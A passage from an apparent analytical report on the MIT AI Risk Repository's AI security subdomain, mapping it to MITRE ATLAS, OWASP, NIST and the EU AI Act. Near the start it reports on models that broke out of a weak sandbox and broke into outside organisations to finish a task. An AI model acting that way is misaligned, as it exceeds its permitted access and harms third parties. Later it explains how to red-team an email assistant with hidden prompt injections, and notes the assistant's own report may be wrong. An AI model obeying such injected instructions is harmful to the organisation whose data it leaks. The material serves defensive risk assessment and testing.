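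The incidents involve break-ins, but they don't fit well in 2.2 because the victims were outside organisations, and 2.2 is about weaknesses in AI systems and in the software and hardware behind them. The cyberattack subdomain doesn't fit well either, since it covers people who use AI to attack, and nobody appears to have told the models to attack these organisations.

That leaves 7.1, on AI systems that act against human goals, and 7.2, on dangerous capabilities, which include skill at hacking. The team separated the two to distinguish what AI systems do from what they are able to do. A break-in is something a model did, so 7.1 fits better. The entity is AI. The timing is pre-deployment if only the developers had the model, even though the damage was outside the laboratory. If the account says the model broke in to complete its task, the intent is coded as intentional, because the break-in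 was an expected result of pursuing a goal. If the account doesn't explain why the break-in happened, the intent is coded as "other".

The weak sandbox is a different risk, and it does belong in 2.2 because it was an exploitable flaw in the software used to develop an AI system. The definition of 2.2 does not require the exploiter to be a person. A coder would normally record the cause as human, unintentional and pre-deployment. Using two entries preserves both readings in the open letter. MIT's incident data can't preserve both, because each incident gets one domain "despite often spanning several", as Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) note in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*.

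### What the counts show

The table compares the two subdomains under privacy and security. Its first five rows show how much the source documents contain on each subject, and the rest show how the team coded the causes and timing.

| | 2.1 Privacy | 2.2 Security |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coded risks | 5% | 7% |
| Approximate number of records | 75 | 105 |
| Documents with at least one record | 41 | 25 |
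| Share of documents | 56% | 34% |
| Records per document, roughly | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Human cause | 26% | 78% |
| Intentional | 13% | 75% |
| Human and intentional together | 12% | 69% |
| Pre-deployment | 13% | 23% |
| Post-deployment | 56% | 58% |

The number of records is an estimate based on the rounded percentages and the 1,506 coded risks. PromptRiskDB lists 108 records under 2.2, which is close to this estimate.

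Security has more records than privacy but appears in far fewer documents. This is probably because authors who discuss security tend to list attacks one by one, and each becomes a record, whereas authors who discuss privacy often write a single entry about leaks. In PromptRiskDB's copy, IBM's AI Risk Atlas supplies ten of the 2.2 records, and *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* and *Generative AI Misuse* supply nine each. Together, these three documents account for about a quarter of the subdomain's records. The share of documents is therefore a better measure of how widely authors recognise a risk than the share of records, which mostly reflects how finely they divide it.

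The causal figures fit the idea that 2.2 is about attackers. Across the whole database, 38% of risks have a human cause and 35% are intentional, about half the figures for 2.2. The privacy figures are very different from those for 2.2, because authors usually describe an AI system that leaks something by accident. Still, 12% of the privacy records, or about nine, are both human and intentional, and some of these are the attacks that make privacy hard to separate from 2.2.

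In 2.2, 31% of the records are not coded as both human-caused and intentional. Some of these concern bugs that nobody planted, and others describe a weakness without identifying who would exploit it. Risks in 2.2 typically involve an attacker, but they don't have to. The share of pre-deployment risks in 2.2 is well above the 13% for the whole database, which makes sense because poisoning happens during training.

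In their text on intent, Slattery and colleagues give 75% as the intentional share for "2.1 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", but their table shows that the name and the percentage belong to 2.2. The intentional share for 2.1 is 13%.

None of these numbers measures how often attacks happen or how much damage they do, because Slattery and colleagues say they did not capture likelihood or severity. The 7% is the share of risks in a collection of general frameworks that were mainly about this subject. It would probably be higher if they had not excluded taxonomies that cover only attacks. The 78% describes how authors wrote about risks, many of which had not yet happened, so it does not mean that people cause 78% of security failures in AI systems.

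### How far to trust the codes

Three authors shared the coding. One person coded each record and discussed it with the team when that seemed necessary. One of the three did all three rounds that shaped the Domain Taxonomy. Nobody has tested whether people outside the team would choose the same codes. The team measured high agreement between two people screening documents for the review, but deciding whether a document belongs in a review is much easier than choosing among 24 subdomains.

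Slattery and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They say they tried to copy risks word for word and calibrated their judgements extensively, but agree that having two people extract and code every risk would reduce bias and error. They also call for a study with outside coders. Calibration within a team cannot show whether people outside it would read the definitions the same way, which a shared vocabulary requires.

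Such a study would have to do more than report how often the coders agreed. Suppose two people each put 7% of records in 2.2 completely at random. They would agree about whether a record belongs there 87% of the time, because most of the time both would say no. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 95% of records, kappa would be $(0.95 - 0.87)/(1 - 0.87)$, or about 0.62, which is respectable but much less impressive than 95%. Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree on every record.

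The totals are more reliable than the individual codes. Moving the three inference records discussed above from 2.2 to 2.1 would reduce PromptRiskDB's count from 108 to 105, still 7% of the coded risks. But anyone relying on the code of a single record should read its text first. Two people classifying risks for an organisation should each code the same sample separately before they divide up the rest.

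## How to use the category with security frameworks

A hospital that buys a chatbot may have staff who worry about privacy and discrimination but nobody who worries about attackers. If the hospital works through all 24 subdomains, someone has to write an answer under 2.2, even if only to say that the chatbot never reads text from outsiders. The hospital can then show its board or a regulator that it considered security along with the other 23 subdomains.

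An entry under 2.2 may record that attackers could poison a model's training data, but it doesn't include the steps of the attack, a test for it or a control against it. It also doesn't include a likelihood or severity, because Slattery and colleagues did not collect them. For those details, the hospital needs the specialist frameworks that the review's rules excluded and some facts about its own systems.

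### Frameworks that supply the detail

MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is organised into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage (such as gaining access or getting data out), and techniques, which are ways to achieve those aims. Each technique has an identifier, and case studies describe known attacks technique by technique. This makes ATLAS useful for planning a test or writing up an incident. MITRE releases new versions several times a year, so citations of a technique should include the version.

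OWASP writes for people who build applications. Its lists are short and ranked, and each entry describes a kind of risk, with example attacks and advice on prevention. The 2025 list for LLM applications runs from prompt injection (LLM01) to unbounded consumption (LLM10), and Mindgard's *The Top 10 AI Security Risks (and How to Defend Against Them)* names all ten. In December 2025 OWASP added a list for agents, labelled 2026, which starts with attackers who redirect an agent's goal. Limiting a list to ten entries makes it quick to read, but some entries have to be very broad.

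The March 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2 mainly supplies definitions. It treats predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI. It describes classes of attack by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The attacker's knowledge matters a lot in practice, because someone who has a copy of a classifier can calculate an adversarial example directly, while someone who can only query it has to search by trial and error.

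In December 2025 the networking company Cisco tried to combine AI security and AI safety in one framework. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco's reason is that attackers combine the two. For example, one prompt injection might both get past a content filter and steal data. The framework lists each technique under one objective, although Cisco acknowledges that many techniques serve several, so its users face much the same problem as MIT's coders when an item fits more than one category.

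Cisco sells security products, so its comparison of its own framework with the alternatives needs some caution. Cisco rated its framework alongside MITRE's ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and the AI industry's guidelines on seven dimensions. Its own framework got a "yes" on all seven, and none of the others got more than one. One of the seven was "unified integration", which is what Cisco had set out to build. ATLAS got a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had that autumn added techniques for attacks on agents. The ratings are not a good reason to choose Cisco's framework, but it may still suit a team that wants a single list for attacks and harmful output.

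### Matching the categories

The crosswalk below matches attack families in 2.2 to the nearest category in each framework. A blank means the framework has no separate category for that family.

| Attack family | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP, LLM applications (2025) | OWASP, agents (2026) | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through material the system reads | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
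| Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreak | LLM01 Prompt Injection | | Direct prompting attack |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM06 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | |
| Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | | Poisoning |
| Compromised software, data or models from suppliers | AI Supply Chain Compromise | LLM03 Supply Chain | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply chain attack |
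| Adversarial examples | Evade AI Model | | | Evasion |
| Model extraction | Extract AI Model | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | | Model extraction |
| Membership inference (mainly 2.1) | Infer Training Data Membership | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | | Membership inference |
| Wasting computing resources | Denial of AI Service | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | | Energy-latency attack |
| Hardware faults such as Rowhammer | | | | |

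The matches between this category and security frameworks are approximate. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so a finding under LLM01, the prompt injection entry, could mean that a user bypassed the developer's rules or that an outsider hijacked the system. Anyone mapping the finding to another framework has to read it to tell which. The OWASP list has no entry with "theft" in its name. It puts model extraction under unbounded consumption, presumably because copying a model takes many queries.

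The bottom row is blank because subdomain 2.2 includes hardware, while these frameworks concentrate on models and the applications around them. For a flaw in a graphics card, a team would do better to use the manufacturer's security notices and a general catalogue such as MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, which covers hardware as well as software.

OWASP's lists also include entries that don't belong under 2.2. LLM09 is misinformation, which has its own subdomain in MIT's scheme (3.1). Rogue agents, the last entry on the list for agents, is closer to 7.1, which covers AI systems that act against human goals.

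### The cybersecurity duties in the EU AI Act

All these frameworks are voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

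Article 15's general duty covers prompt injection, because an injected instruction alters a system's outputs. But the Article's list of attacks does not mention prompt injection, so a company that used the list as a checklist could easily overlook it.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. PPC Land reported that the EU's Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

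### An email assistant, from category to control

Suppose a company has an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the company's files and can send replies. Someone working through the subdomains would note at 2.2 that anyone who knows the email address could attack it. The entry in the company's list of risks might read: "An outsider sends an email containing instructions, and the assistant replies with confidential information." The cause is human and intentional, and the timing is post-deployment.

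In ATLAS, the technique is the indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051.001), because the instruction arrives in something the assistant reads rather than from its user. Another technique, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, describes how the data get out, here through the tool that sends email. Both are worth recording, since the company could stop the attack at either point.

To test for the attack, the company can put a made-up project code in a file that the assistant can open but no outsider should see. A tester then emails the assistant from an outside account and tries to get the code. Some emails should ask for it openly, and others should hide the request in quoted text, an attachment or white lettering. The tester should check the messages that actually leave the company, because the assistant's report of what it did may be wrong. The test also needs some ordinary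 emails, because otherwise an assistant that never replied to anyone would pass.

A clean result means less than it seems to. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 200 failed attempts, $p$ is about 1.5%. An attacker with that success rate who sent 100 different emails would have a $1 - 0.985^{100}$, or 78%, chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula doesn't account for. So the company should use the test to find weaknesses and compare controls, and should not treat a pass as a reason to remove them.

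*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who calls vulnerability to injection a flaw in the model's architecture. According to the expert, only safeguards outside the model can mitigate it, and even those make errors. Controls should therefore limit what a successful injection can achieve.

Reading email from strangers is the assistant's job, so the company can't remove that part of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". It can restrict the assistant's access to private data or its ability to send messages. Allowing replies only to the original sender would not help, because the attacker is the original sender. It would be better to give the assistant only the current conversation and a set of approved public documents whenever it answers an outsider. If a reply needs anything else, the assistant can draft it and an employee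 can approve it after seeing the full text, the recipients and the address behind every link.

Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because an injected instruction may override a rule that exists only in the model's prompt. The company should also keep approvals rare, since people who approve hundreds of messages a day soon stop reading them. The tester then repeats the test with the controls on.

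### Setting the priority

How urgent this is depends on the company. A chapter on AI security from No Starch Press recommends working out which attacks are most likely and most damaging for a particular organisation. Since the repository, the MIT AI Risk Initiative has built several tools that could inform such a judgement, but they contain little about 2.2.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. According to the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the reports are voluntary and vary in quality, so the Initiative treats the trends as indicative only. Its summary describes a rising share of fraud and a falling share of robustness failures, but gives no figure for subdomain 2.2. Any figure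 would probably be too low, because companies have little reason to publicise successful attacks on their own systems. A vulnerability that researchers report before anyone exploits it, as happened with EchoLeak, may not count as an incident.

The mitigation database is more useful for finding possible mitigations than for deciding which to prioritize. It contains 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative coded them with help from a language model and checked the results against human reviewers, according to its page *AI Risk Mitigations*. The codes include the risk that a mitigation addresses, so readers can filter the spreadsheet for 2.2, but the page doesn't give the number of mitigations in that subdomain. The team excluded documents about a single risk, as it did for the risk repository, so specialist lists of security controls are probably missing. The database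 also covers only what people have proposed, so a mitigation that appears often may still be ineffective.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's Priority Risks page, covers how likely and severe AI risks are. It presents the study by Saeri and colleagues that was in the news in July 2026. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers.

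For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI, then assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. They rated only the risks they knew about, and 103 claimed expertise in 2.2.

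Subdomain 2.2 was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was at most 3.44 out of 5, the score of the fifth-ranked risk. Saeri and colleagues print exact severity scores only for those five and plot the rest in charts. The text of the Priority Risks page gives no score for 2.2 either. Readers can see the full distribution by selecting the subdomain in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart. The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including 2.2, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards.

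The experts' comments on 2.2 are more useful for the email assistant. One expert expected attacks to often cause "substantial" harm, defined in the study as up to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. This expert thought better controls would make the worst outcomes less likely, but substantial incidents would stay common because more organisations would use AI. The panel also judged finance highly vulnerable to AI security weaknesses, so a bank has more reason to worry than most companies.

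The expert panel generally gave developers of general-purpose models the most responsibility for fixing these weaknesses, but one expert objected that the vulnerability is in the whole system and that whoever deploys it must manage its security. The objection is convincing for the email assistant, because the company, not the model's developer, decides which files the assistant can open and whether it can send a message without approval.

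Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they work on. The categories are also too broad for a company to use a rating for all of 2.2 to judge how urgent one prompt injection is.

News reports of the study can mislead on this too. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but in the study an outcome could count as catastrophic on financial losses alone. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) presented an average probability of 21.5% as the share of experts, one in five. The study's 21% for "weapons and cyberattacks" concerns people who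 attack with AI, though it is easy to mistake for a figure about subdomain 2.2.

The company can set the priority from what it already knows. An outsider can attempt an attack with one email, so if the test succeeds even occasionally, the company should expect a real attack to succeed eventually. The severity depends on what the assistant can access. If it answers the public and can access only published leaflets, an injection might produce an embarrassing reply, and the company can treat the flaw as routine maintenance. If it can open contracts and payroll files, the company should turn off automatic sending until it has put the controls in place and tested them.
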